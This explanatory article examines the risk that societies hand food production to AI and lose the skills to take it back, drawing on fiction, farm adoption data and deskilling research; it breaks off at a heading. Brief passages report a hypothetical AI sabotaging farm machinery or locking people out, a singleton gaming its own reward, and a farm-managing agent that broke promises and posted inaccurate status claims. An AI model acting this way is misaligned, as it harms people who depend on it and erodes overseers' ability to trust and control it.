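# Dependence on automated food production and the loss of human skills to run it

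## What is the scenario, and where does the idea come from?

Modern societies rely on many machines to produce food, and a growing number of these machines work without an operator. Some writers on AI risk worry that societies could hand nearly all the work of growing, processing and moving food to AI systems and robots, and then lose the people who know how to do that work or repair the equipment. If the automated system later broke down, or people had to shut it down, food supplies could collapse with nobody able to take over.

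The worry is older than AI. Novelists described versions of it in 1872 and 1909, and it had appeared in the academic literature on AI catastrophe by 2018. No society has yet handed its food supply to AI and then lost it, so the case for the worry relies on argument and on evidence from other fields, mainly aviation, medicine, anthropology, farm history and disaster research.

### The chain

The scenario has five steps:

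1. Societies hand the work of food production to machines.
2. The human skills behind that work fade, because nobody practises or teaches them.
3. The machines stop over a wide area.
4. People try to take over and find that the means of doing so are missing.
5. Society fails to recover.

Each step needs its own evidence. Driverless tractors are evidence for the first step but almost none for the fourth. Pilots who fly badly after years on autopilot are evidence for the second, but their case differs from the scenario because airlines still employ pilots and a pilot's loss of skill doesn't cause starvation.

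The probability of the whole chain is found by multiplying together the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. If each of those were 50%, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. These odds are invented, and only show how quickly the probability falls over a chain of plausible steps. But decades of reliable automation would complete the first step and also remove most of the reasons to keep old skills and tools, so anyone who fully accepts the first step should probably raise their odds on the second and fourth.

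### Terms

*Food production* means farming together with the machinery, inputs, processing and transport it needs to feed people. *Mechanised farming* uses machines that people operate. In *autonomous farming*, the machines also decide and act without an operator, like the self-driving combine harvesters in the University of Cambridge's *Risks of using AI to grow our food are substantial*. A mechanised farm no longer has ploughmen, but it still has a driver, who usually knows what to do when the engine runs badly.

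*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill by a person, a profession or a society after a machine takes over the work. It is often harmless. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of calculators, which have made people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic. That loss matters little because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Farming differs in at least two of these respects. It combines judgements about soil, weather, animals and machinery, and a mistake can ruin a year's crop. Much farming skill is also *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, so manuals would preserve only part of it.

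The *manual fallback* is the people, tools, supplies and procedures that could keep food production going without the automated system. The procedures are easy to overlook, but food cannot move without someone who has the authority to release it, even if a loaded lorry and a competent driver are ready. SciTechDaily's *Replacing Humans With Machines Is Leaving Truckloads of Food To Rot* reports that when digital systems cannot validate a shipment, nobody can release, insure, sell or legally distribute it. *Lock-in* means that going back to an earlier way of working is possible in principle but too costly or slow in practice.

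A *stoppage* is an event in which automated food production stops over a wide area for any reason, including deliberate shutdown. If the robots fail on only one farm, that does not count, because neighbouring farms can make up the difference. A stoppage could result from a *common-mode failure*, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a weakness. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, warns that whole sectors may come to rely on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which other companies build their products, making them a single point of failure. According to the same study, a fault could spread quickly through a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control or logistics. These are expert judgements about a possible future.

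Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between three outcomes. *Collapse* is the breakdown of complex society, *extinction* is the death of all humans, and *permanent disempowerment* is survival without lasting influence over the future. A famine could kill billions of people without causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. Whether the loss would be permanent is a separate question. *Resilient foods* are foods that people could produce at scale when normal farming or industry is disrupted (seaweed is one candidate), and they are mostly relevant to the last two steps of the chain.

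### A sudden version and a slow one

The scenario has a sudden version, in which the system stops and people starve, and a slow version, in which the machines keep producing food, perhaps better than people ever did. In the slow version, people can no longer do without the machines, so they cannot refuse, replace or switch off whatever runs the supply. The lack of a fallback therefore harms them even if the third step of the chain, the system stopping, never happens.

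Writing on AI risk includes two related ideas. *Enfeeblement* is the weakening of human abilities through reliance on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as the sum of countless small decisions to delegate. *Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a civilisational disaster, provides the best test for the slow version: whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", rather than whether people keep a nominal right to withdraw it. An organisation can have the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to the switch, but be unable to use either because it has no workable alternative. The paper's examples are finance, communications, logistics, medicine and critical infrastructure. Food fits the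 pattern at least as well, since people can go longer without a bank transfer than without eating. The paper does not treat the outcome as inevitable, because independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures would all reduce the harm from an interruption.

Better engineering affects the two versions differently. More reliable machines make the sudden version less likely because they stop less often. But they also give people less reason to keep a fallback, which makes the slow version more likely and any stoppage that does happen worse.

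### Butler and Forster

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early statement of the idea. Its narrator finds a country without modern machinery and translates the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to give it up. The treatise argues that machines are evolving faster than people and will end up as their masters. To show how much people already depend on machines, it imagines humanity losing all of them at once, down to knives and clothing, along with all knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food. It predicts that people would die out within six weeks, apart from a few stragglers who would soon be worse off than monkeys.

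The result follows from the premises, because Butler's author assumes away tools, knowledge and stored food, which are more or less what a manual fallback consists of. The rest of the novel suggests the opposite. The Erewhonians destroyed every kind of machine less than 271 years old, after a civil war over the question that reportedly halved the population. They could give up the newer machines because they still had older tools, and they are living quite comfortably with them when the narrator arrives.

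E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes how people lose the knowledge to run their machines, which Butler left out. People live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine provides their air, light, food, beds and conversation. The engineers who understood it are dead. They left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion, but there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". Every year, people tend the Machine more efficiently but less intelligently.

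Then small things go wrong. Gasping sounds interrupt the music, the artificial fruit turns mouldy, and the bathwater stinks. People complain, and after a while they stop noticing. The first failure nobody can get used to is that the beds do not appear, all over the world. The committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, admits that the apparatus itself needs repair. As the light fades, people talk of emergency measures, and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. Finally the communication system fails, then the light and the air, and people die in the tunnels.

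Forster's story is not evidence that any of this is likely, but it gets a surprising amount of the mechanism right in theory, or at least makes it specific enough to check. In the story, specialisation alone destroys people's understanding of the whole system, without anyone deciding to forget. Written instructions survive but do not help. The repair system is also automated, so it fails along with everything else, and retraining starts only once the lights are going out. The ending is milder than its reputation. Civilisation collapses, but Kuno, a dying rebel, says he has met people living on the surface, outside the Machine. Humanity survives because these people never depended on it.

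### The empty farm

James Burke's BBC television series *Connections* extended the idea to farming itself. Its first episode, "The Trigger Effect" (1978), begins with the blackout of 9 November 1965, when one relay at a power station near Niagara tripped and the resulting cascade left 30 million people in the dark. People mostly coped that night. An obstetrician at Mount Sinai Hospital delivered a baby by touch, and pilots landed about 200 jets with the help of radios on parked aircraft. These manual fallbacks worked because the people involved still had the skill.

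Burke then asks what would happen if the power stayed off. His imaginary refugees leave the city and, with a lot of luck, reach an abandoned farm. The petrol pump is empty, so the tractor is useless. The water supply, the milking parlour and the hoist all need electricity. They find an old plough and animals to pull it. Burke asks whether they could use it, and whether they would know what to sow, when to sow it and which part of the plant to eat.

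The farm in *Connections* is mechanised but not autonomous, so dependence on power and fuel is enough to create the trap without any AI. Burke has to suppose that the farm is empty, because a real farm in 1978 would have had someone on it who knew the land, even if he had never ploughed with oxen. Autonomous farming could remove the farmer and make empty farms normal.

### From computers to a world-running AI

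Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) introduced the idea to the study of AI catastrophe in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted several dozen scenarios by how capable the AI is and by whose actions cause the harm, and they counted only human extinction or the end of civilisation as catastrophes. Denkenberger also belongs to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on food supply after global catastrophes. Food appears in two different places in the classification.

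One source for the idea is Turchin and Denkenberger's passage on computer viruses equipped with narrow AI, meaning AI that is good at one kind of task. They argue that power generation, transport and food production once ran without computers but are coming to depend on them completely. If the trend continues, turning the computers off will leave people without food, heating or medicine. Some facilities, such as nuclear plants and dams, also become dangerous when nobody maintains them. The passage gives no figures for how far the shift has gone. Turchin and Denkenberger also doubt that a virus confined to one domain would cause extinction, and suggest that people could switch off the most vulnerable systems in time. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with their warning that turning the computers off would leave people without food.

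The scenario also appears at the far end of Turchin and Denkenberger's timeline, where a single AI that governs the world, a "singleton", halts. Everything it controls would stop, possibly including critical infrastructure, though some of its robots might carry on unsupervised, which could be worse. Turchin and Denkenberger list many possible causes. A stray particle could flip a bit in the central computer. The AI could write a bug into its own new version, or lose control of its surroundings while it restarts. It might finish its task, find a way to reward itself for doing nothing, or conclude that no goal can be justified and stop acting. Testing would not reliably catch such faults, because the number of possible internal states grows combinatorially with the system's complexity.

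They also rely on Alan Turing's halting problem, but they claim more than it shows. Turing proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Programmers can still prove that particular programs will or will not stop, and they routinely do. The theorem also doesn't cover crashes caused by damaged chips. Complexity is still a practical worry, but for reasons that don't depend on Turing's proof.

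Applied to food, the halting case is an extreme common-mode failure, in which one fault in one controller stops everything. Turchin and Denkenberger call late-stage halting a low-probability event. They allow that a superhuman AI might design its own safe mode, or that a less centralised design might resist bugs better, though with a greater risk of war between AIs. They discuss dependence and stoppage but say little about human skill, and they don't explain why nobody could take over the work.

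### Smith on farm software

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, describes two routes to starvation in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, an essay from early 2026. He writes that more or less every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in the developed world now runs on software, and that people wrote most of it but AI will soon write all of it. In the first scenario, a hostile AI pushes malicious updates to farm machinery, takes it over or wipes its software. In the second, the software "just stops working for some reason" ten years from now, without any malice, and too few human programmers remain to get it running again. He compares this with the supply chains that turned out, in 2020, to have traded robustness for efficiency.

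The skill that disappears in Smith's essay is programming, not ploughing as in Burke's story. Smith's farmers may still know their land but have a combine that will not start. Disaster therefore takes fewer steps, because farming skill need not fade first, but recovery may also be easier if a fairly small group of engineers could restart many machines. Smith's evidence that programming skill is fading comes partly from a randomised trial of software developers, which supports only the second step of the chain. He also moves from machinery in the developed world to the entire human population starting to starve within weeks, without accounting for farmers who use hand tools or simple machines. He cites *The Machine Stops* as a story of mass starvation, although Forster's people die when the air and light fail and the city breaks apart.

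Smith worries more about engineered viruses, and he does not rank this scenario near the top of his fears because AI development is fragmented. If the AI running the tractors goes wrong, people can probably use a rival AI to fix it, unless the AIs collude or the faulty one locks everyone out. This is a fair objection to the sudden version, as long as the rival does not share the fault or depend on whatever has failed. It does not answer the slow version, because a society that needs a second AI to fix the first still cannot feed itself without AI.

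## How much of food production already runs without people?

Very little food production runs without people. Computers now steer most tractors on large American grain farms, but someone is usually in the cab, and people still choose the crop, decide when to start and fix problems. Smith is right that farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, but most of that software helps a driver rather than replacing one. Fully autonomous farming covers only a few tasks, mainly tillage, weeding and milking, though the occasional farmer has automated more on their own.

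Most of the detailed figures are American, and many come from John Deere, North America's largest maker of farm equipment, which has an interest in making adoption look fast.

### Steering, tillage and planting

Autosteer uses GPS to keep a tractor, sprayer or combine on its line while the operator watches everything else. In 2023, 52% of midsize American farms and 70% of large crop farms used it, up from single digits in the early 2000s, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. Agriculture Dive reports that the share among small farms was 9%. Earlier surveys by the Economic Research Service measured acres instead of farms, and found autosteer in use on 58.4% of corn acres in 2016 and 64.5% of cotton acres in 2019. This is still mechanised farming, since a driver has to take the wheel if the signal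 drops out.

Tillage, which breaks up soil before planting, was the first big field task that Deere offered to do with nobody on board. Deere released a kit for it in February 2025, after five years of work with test customers (John Deere, 2025). The farmer drives into an already mapped field, sets the depth and pattern, adjusts the tool and leaves, as a Deere manager explains in AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025). Deere then extended the option to more tillage tools, including older ones that owners can upgrade (John Deere, 2026). Tillage is a sensible place to start because a badly tilled strip can usually be redone, whereas a planting mistake may ruin that season's crop.

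Sales of "autonomy ready" machines are a poor guide to how many operate without a driver. DTN Progressive Farmer's *New Deere Tractors, Plus Combine, Planter Tech* (2026) describes tractors with this label, which means that owners could equip them for driverless work later. Many owners may never do so.

No American farmer had planted a whole crop without a driver until spring 2026. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Quint Pottinger did it on 2,000 acres in Kentucky with a retrofit kit, a fairly small tractor and an eight-row planter. At about 5:30 in the morning he sends a text message that wakes the tractor's computer. By six he has checked the cameras and pressed go, and the tractor plants corn until around midnight. No company ran the operation for him, so this was commercial farming rather than a demonstration. But Pottinger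 is an eighth-generation farmer who knows what a good seedbed looks like, and the combine still had a driver at harvest.

### Weeds and spraying

Deere's See & Spray, on sale since 2021, makes thousands of small spraying decisions faster than any person could. Cameras along the boom scan more than 2,500 square feet a second for weeds, and the machine opens individual nozzles over them. The farmer still chooses the chemical and the day. John Deere (2025) reports that customers used the system on more than five million acres in the 2025 season and cut their use of one class of herbicide by nearly half. AgTechNavigator's *John Deere highlights automation advancements, Brazilian innovation at investor day* (2025) puts the land on Deere's data platform at 500 million acres, so five million is about 1% of that total. A second generation of the sprayer can also apply products other than herbicides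 and scout the field as it goes, according to AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026).

Weeding robots are in commercial use too, on a smaller scale. *Indiana produce farm turns to AI-based robots to eliminate weeds* (Roseboro, 2025) describes a family farm that grows vegetables on 600 acres and uses robots from Greenfield Robotics instead of herbicides. The farm's sweet corn reached Whole Foods with a "Robot-Weeded" label, which suggests that weeding by robot is still unusual.

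### Harvest

Grain harvesting has long been mechanised, but it is not yet autonomous. Combines have cut grain and beans since the 1930s, as the Chicago Tribune notes, while people still pick most fruit and vegetables by hand. The newest combines adjust themselves as they work. Deere's Matt Percy told Daily (2026), in *Inside John Deere’s tech innovation strategy*, that automation makes the company's X9 combine up to 20% more productive, with an operator still in the cab.

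Sweet corn production is partly automated. A machine can harvest the corn, but people have to grade it before it goes to market. UF/IFAS's *Fall Sweet Corn in Putnam County* (2025) explains that each stalk often carries a second ear that doesn't ripen properly, and it is almost impossible to set the cutting height to miss it. For lettuce, strawberries and similar crops, much of the new machinery is at the stage of field demonstrations, like the one described in Western Growers' *White Pickup Trucks, Real Farm Problems and a Good Day for AgTech* (2026).

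### Milk and indoor crops

Robotic milking is probably the most autonomous routine job in farming. The machine does most or all of the labour-intensive steps, while people look after the animals' health, breeding and feed. According to USDA figures in FERN's *Two thirds of large crop farms use precision agriculture technology, says report*, 19% of large American milk-producing farms used robotic milking. It also leaves the least time to switch to manual work if the machines fail, because cows need milking every day, while fieldwork can often be delayed for a few days.

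Computers have managed greenhouse heating, ventilation and irrigation for decades, with a grower choosing the settings. Hemming and colleagues (2019) tested whether AI could choose the settings too. Five teams ran cucumber greenhouses remotely for four months, while experienced growers ran another compartment for comparison. One team outperformed the growers. Staff on site still did the pruning and picking.

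Vertical farms, which grow crops in stacked layers under lamps, were expected to automate the most, but many of them failed. Bowery Farming closed in 2024, and Plenty filed for bankruptcy protection in 2025. Abundant Robotics, which built an apple-picking robot, shut down in 2021, and the British robot maker Small Robot Company shut down in 2024. Some growers give up tools that disappoint them. One urban lettuce farmer says in RFD-TV's *Urban farmers are leaning into artificial intelligence for growing power!* that his AI system spotted nutrient deficiencies before a horticulturist would have, but that his company retired it because it could not determine key data. He now uses AI mostly for flavour profiles and menus.

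These failures slow the first step of the chain but don't rule it out. Even a robot that works can cost more than the labour it saves, though that can change within a few years if wages rise or robots get cheaper.

### Advice, processing and transport

AI has spread into farm offices with less attention. *The first job AI found on farm?* (Morrison, 2026) reports that a group of large British farms uses it mainly to extract and tidy data from systems that don't share data with each other, and hardly at all for autonomous decisions, though the farmers would eventually like a virtual adviser. Deere has introduced an assistant called JD that uses a farm's own records to answer questions, and High Plains Journal's *Deere introduces JD, AI assistant* (2026) presents it as keeping farmers in control. In the American Midwest, Syngenta and the crop-monitoring company Taranis supply AI tools to the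 retailers that sell farmers their chemicals and often advise them, according to AgWired's *Syngenta Making AI Part of Farmer Solutions* (2026). Farmers there could therefore be following AI advice without having bought an AI product.

Automated advice matters for this scenario because it concerns judgement, which is harder to replace than driving. A farmer who checks recommendations against the field keeps the skill. The evidence on deskilling bears on whether farmers continue to check.

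Beyond the farm, mills, dairies and bottling plants already run largely automatically, with small crews to monitor and repair them, but it still takes many workers to cut meat and sort produce. Drivers still move most food by road, though a lorry often cannot leave until a computer system authorises it. In one case, shipments were stranded because nobody could release them without digital approval. In distribution, machines have therefore taken over decisions sooner than physical work, whereas on farms they have mostly taken over the physical work first.

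### AI agents as farm managers

The systems described so far each automate a single task. A few people have tried to put an AI in charge of a whole farm, or at least a small part of one.

The best documented attempt is Proof of Corn, which began in January 2026 after the investor Fred Wilson argued that AI could write code but not affect the physical world. The entrepreneur Seth Goldstein set up an agent called Farmer Fred, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to have sweet corn grown and sold at a New York market by 2 August. In *Can AI Grow Corn?*, Xu (2026) describes her correspondence with the agent. By spring it had emailed landowners, farmers and research institutes, run more than a hundred daily checks, bought a $12.99 web domain and, after a month of weather concerns, got seed planted. The project's website called it fully autonomous, but in emails to Xu the agent named Goldstein and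 two colleagues as the real authorities. One of them, Dan Nelson, works a family farm in Iowa. The agent also promised Xu three times to remove her email address from the website, but traces of it stayed up.

Farmer Fred (2026), the agent's own log, shows that Nelson finished planting on 22 May and then asked about the equipment that was supposed to monitor the crop. From about 9 June the agent ran a check roughly every six hours, and in nearly every entry it gave his question top priority but ended with the note "Executed: none". It recorded more than eight days without an answer by 12 June, but only five on 14 June. In one entry it recognised that the problem "isn't being resolved through my autonomous actions alone". Three weeks after Nelson had planted the seeds, the agent was posting on social media that they were "sitting in my truck". By then it was working towards a harvest on 8 August,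 six days after the corn was meant to be on sale.

This was a single plot of about 10,000 square feet (a quarter of an acre), and the trouble may lie as much in the software around the model as in the model itself. Better models and tidier software could do a lot better. The agent failed at keeping track of what had already happened and at completing a simple exchange with the one man in the field, not at agronomy. The man planted the corn anyway because he knew how.

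Claude did better with a single tomato plant, where sensors and switches connected it directly to the plant's surroundings. According to AutonCorp's *100 days*, Claude tended the plant from seed for a hundred days, ending in March 2026 with six to eight ripe tomatoes. A talk listed as Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026) covered, among other topics, a crash on day 30. Controlling an indoor pot is much closer to running a greenhouse than a farm, and this sort of management seems most likely to work first in greenhouses.

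### Robots for the remaining jobs

Picking soft fruit, clearing a blocked planter and replacing a bearing are manual jobs that special-purpose machines do badly. General-purpose robots might eventually take them over. Mercedes-Benz has tried out humanoid robots for handling work in its factories, and researchers are testing whether general-purpose AI models can control such robots.

Farms are harder for robots to work in than factories. Car parts are rigid, uniform and well lit, while a ripe strawberry is soft, irregular and may be hidden under a wet leaf. Robots still matter a great deal for this scenario, because any that could do repairs would remove an accidental safeguard. As long as machines need people to unblock and mend them, some practical knowledge stays on the farm.

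### Who can still farm

About 892 million people worked in agriculture in 2022, or 26% of the world's workers, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. The share was 40% in 2000. Roughly half of workers in sub-Saharan Africa and more than two-fifths in India farm, compared with fewer than 2% in the United States.

The remaining farmers in rich countries are also old. The 2022 US Census of Agriculture put the average American producer at 58.1 years. Eurostat found that nearly 58% of farm managers in the European Union were at least 55 in 2020, and only about 12% were under 40. In Japan's 2020 farm census, people who mainly farm for a living averaged nearly 68. Much of the practical knowledge in these places belongs to people who will retire within about fifteen years, with or without AI.

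Small farms produce a good part of the world's food, though less than people often claim. In *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?*, Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini (2021) counted more than 608 million farms. Those under two hectares made up 84% of the total, occupied about 12% of the farmland and produced roughly 35% of the food. The largest 1% of farms occupied more than 70% of the farmland. Ricciardi and colleagues (2018) had estimated a similar share of food from small farms, 30–34%, from crop data for 55 countries.

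The scenario of relying on automated farming and losing the skills to replace it best fits wheat, maize and soybeans in North America, Australia, parts of Europe and the big farms of Brazil, where fields are large and uniform and few people still work them. It fits cassava in Nigeria or vegetables in Bangladesh much less well, because large numbers of people there still grow food with hand tools or small machines, and will for some time. But the most automated crops are grains and oilseeds, which supply most of the world's calories directly or as animal feed. If the automation stopped, a rich country would still have people to pick strawberries but would lose the grain it needs for bread. Some countries with many small farmers would be affected too, because they import a lot of grain from the mechanised exporters.

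The number of farmers also overstates how many people could grow food if automated production failed. An American grain farmer is included in that number, but he knows how to grow corn with a large tractor, bought seed and diesel, and few people in his county could grow it without them.

### Why farmers buy the machines

Farmers' reasons for using this technology, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, include higher yields, less labour time, lower spending on inputs, less fatigue, and better soil or less environmental damage. Deere paid for soybean trials that outside researchers ran in seven states, in which targeted spraying yielded an average of two bushels an acre more than spraying the whole field. Deere's funding is a reason for some caution about the size of the gain, but a gain is plausible because less herbicide lands on the crop's leaves. Deere also charges for the sprayer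 by the acre and waives the fee if the sprayer saves nothing, which makes it cheap to try.

Labour may be the strongest force pushing farms towards automation. The Chicago Tribune reports that one Illinois grower spends tens of thousands of dollars to bring in workers for a few months each year, and that labour costs discourage farmers there from growing anything except corn and soybeans. A labour shortage can therefore push farms towards the crops that are easiest to automate, even before they buy any robots.

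Tight finances can keep farmers from automating or push them to do it. Daily's *John Deere anticipates ag machinery recovery in 2027* (2026) reports that they held back machinery sales in 2026, with Deere's net income down 3% to $4.86 billion. Farmers who can't afford a new tractor won't buy a driverless one. But Pottinger turned to a driverless tractor because money was short. After three years of drought he had already cut fertiliser, employees and equipment, and after talking to his lender he had to either cut costs again or quit farming. The driverless tractor has kept his family farm going.

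Most farmers have not gone that far. Cyndi Young-Puyear, the farm director of a rural radio network, came home from the 2026 Farm Progress Show convinced that most of them are not ready to turn the farm over to a computer. In her column, *Future of farming is already here* (2026), she lists cost, reliability, cybersecurity and data ownership among their worries. She also recalls that when she was growing up, nobody needed a computer to know what was happening in the field, because her father had spent a lifetime paying attention.

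Pottinger's case suggests that automation is not the only reason farming is losing people like him. He had let employees go before the driverless tractor arrived, and in much of the rich world young people had left farming long before anyone offered to automate it. A country that refused autonomous machinery would still need to find people willing to drive tractors.

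## Do people lose skills when machines do the work?

People lose skills they stop using, and beginners who let a machine do the hard parts tend to learn less. The evidence for both is decent. The effects over decades are far less certain, because most experiments last between ten minutes and a few months and mostly involve pilots, doctors, students and programmers.

"Deskilling" can mean that a trained person gets worse, a newcomer never learns, or a profession stops teaching. A 58-year-old grain farmer who has let a computer steer for fifteen years is probably a bit rusty at steering. His daughter has never planted a field any other way, so she never learned the skill. If the local college then drops planter set-up from its course because planters now set themselves up, her children won't learn it there either.

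A farmer whose skills have faded is the easiest to help. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that a trained person's decline will show up in assessments they used to pass. The remedy, in principle, is simply to restore the practice that the machine took away. But detecting the decline this way requires someone to run assessments, and few farmers have ever had to pass one.

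### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why trained operators get worse. She was writing about people who run industrial plants, and she took some of her examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. These remaining tasks are rare and hard, and the operator no longer does the easy, frequent ones that used to keep them in practice.

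Operators' physical skills fade when machines do the work. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the output swing back and forth. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

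Knowledge fades as well. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by doing things to it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't stick. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, which someone just woken by an alarm has had no chance to do.

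Watching the machine doesn't solve the problem, because even a motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display that rarely changes. Designers therefore add an alarm, but someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks. A control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training, even though companies are then least likely to see the point of it. Operators themselves sometimes see the point of practice. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

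*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper, and it applies only partly to farms. Bainbridge worried about operators who had seconds or minutes to act, whereas a farmer whose driverless planter stops can usually walk out and look at it. Her point about knowledge applies in full. Pottinger, the Kentucky farmer with the driverless planter, could judge a seedbed because he had years of planting experience, but the next person to run the machine may not be able to.

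### How quickly unused skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on practical skills that involve movement. People who stopped practising lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Earlier reviews, based on fewer studies, had also found that skills fade more over longer gaps in practice, and more for thinking tasks than for physical ones.

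These average half-lives are unreliable for long gaps because few studies retested people after more than six months. A separate meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a moderate average loss of 0.38 standard deviations across 111 results. Losses were very small within a day and larger after that, but they did not grow steadily.

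Farming shows why the 6.5 months shouldn't be taken too literally. Grain farmers plant for a few weeks in spring and then don't plant again for most of a year, yet they don't forget half of how to do it in between. They have planted dozens of times, and the first field of the season probably brings back anything they have forgotten. People in skill-decay studies have typically just been trained, so they have much less experience to draw on. Autonomous planting would take away the yearly practice, and a farmer who skipped ten seasons would have gone without it for much longer than the people in most of these studies.

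### Pilots

Pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument, because they spend most of a flight supervising a computer but must be able to take over. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours in the air, and all had trained thoroughly in flying by hand and navigating by radio beacon. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep in practice, but only two of them turned off every other aid as well, and none practised navigating by beacon.

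The pilots' hand control had held up well. During the arrival phase, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases with all the aids off and in 4 of 48 with the autopilot on, not a significant difference. They did worst with only some of the automation on. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when steering by hand with the computer's guidance and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with everything off. A similar pattern on arrival made Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots may not fully understand the automatic throttle when it works without the autopilot.

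The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. Without the flight computer, they had to keep track of where they were and decide what came next. They missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, with an average error of 4,686 feet in those five cases. They also struggled to recognise failed instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks, so attentive supervision may preserve some skill.

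The study had 16 volunteers and no record of how well they had flown before, so it can't show that any of them got worse. But Casner and colleagues were following up a 1971 experiment that also found a difference between manual and mental skills. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost a good deal of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight.

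For farming, this suggests that steering a tractor is not the most worrying skill to lose. It also suggests that a partly failed system could be harder to work with than one that has stopped completely, at least for people who have only seen it fully working.

### Doctors

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help find polyps. According to Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 procedures. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4%. HMP Global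 Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point drop.

Other researchers dispute that this was a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists their objections:

- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find.
- Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, and slower withdrawal finds more.
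- The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.
- An earlier randomised trial had found that this class of AI did not improve detection at all, which makes it odd that doctors would come to depend on it.

There is also some evidence against skill loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI.

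If the Polish drop is real, the doctors had more likely got used to letting the computer look for polyps than forgotten what polyps look like. They had thousands of procedures behind them and had used the AI for a few months at most, which is too short a time to forget. A habit like that should be easier to reverse than lost knowledge, but while it lasts, doctors miss the same polyps as they would if they had forgotten. Likewise, a farmer who has stopped walking the fields misses disease he still knows how to recognise.

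*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a trial that could distinguish lost skill from reduced effort, different patients and general trends. Every team would eventually get the AI tool, in random order, and researchers would test how well each team worked without it. They could also randomly assign extra training to see whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline.

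### A firm that removed its software

In most studies, people work without the machine for only an hour or so. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a firm that stopped using its software permanently. The software tracked the value of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, as they aged. It seemed to work well, but managers decided to drop it. Rinta-Kahila told Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* that the accountants could no longer do the task themselves, which caused major problems for clients.

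Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. As people rely more on the software, they and their organisation become complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, stop maintaining their competence and check the results less carefully. Their skill erodes, which gives them more reason to rely on the software. Workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss. In what appears to be an earlier account of the same case, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) call the loss latent because it became apparent only after the system was gone.

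A test would easily reveal a trained person's loss of skill, but an office has no reason to hold one while its software works, and neither does a farm while its yields are fine, so the decline may go unnoticed.

The accounting study covers a single firm, with no comparison firm, and its evidence doesn't distinguish accountants who had forgotten the work from any who had joined later and never learned it. Still, it is the closest of all these studies to the fourth step of the scenario, in which people try to take over and can't. The managers had some warning because they had chosen to remove the software, and other firms still knew how to do the accounts. A country whose automated food production stopped might have neither advantage.

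### Beginners

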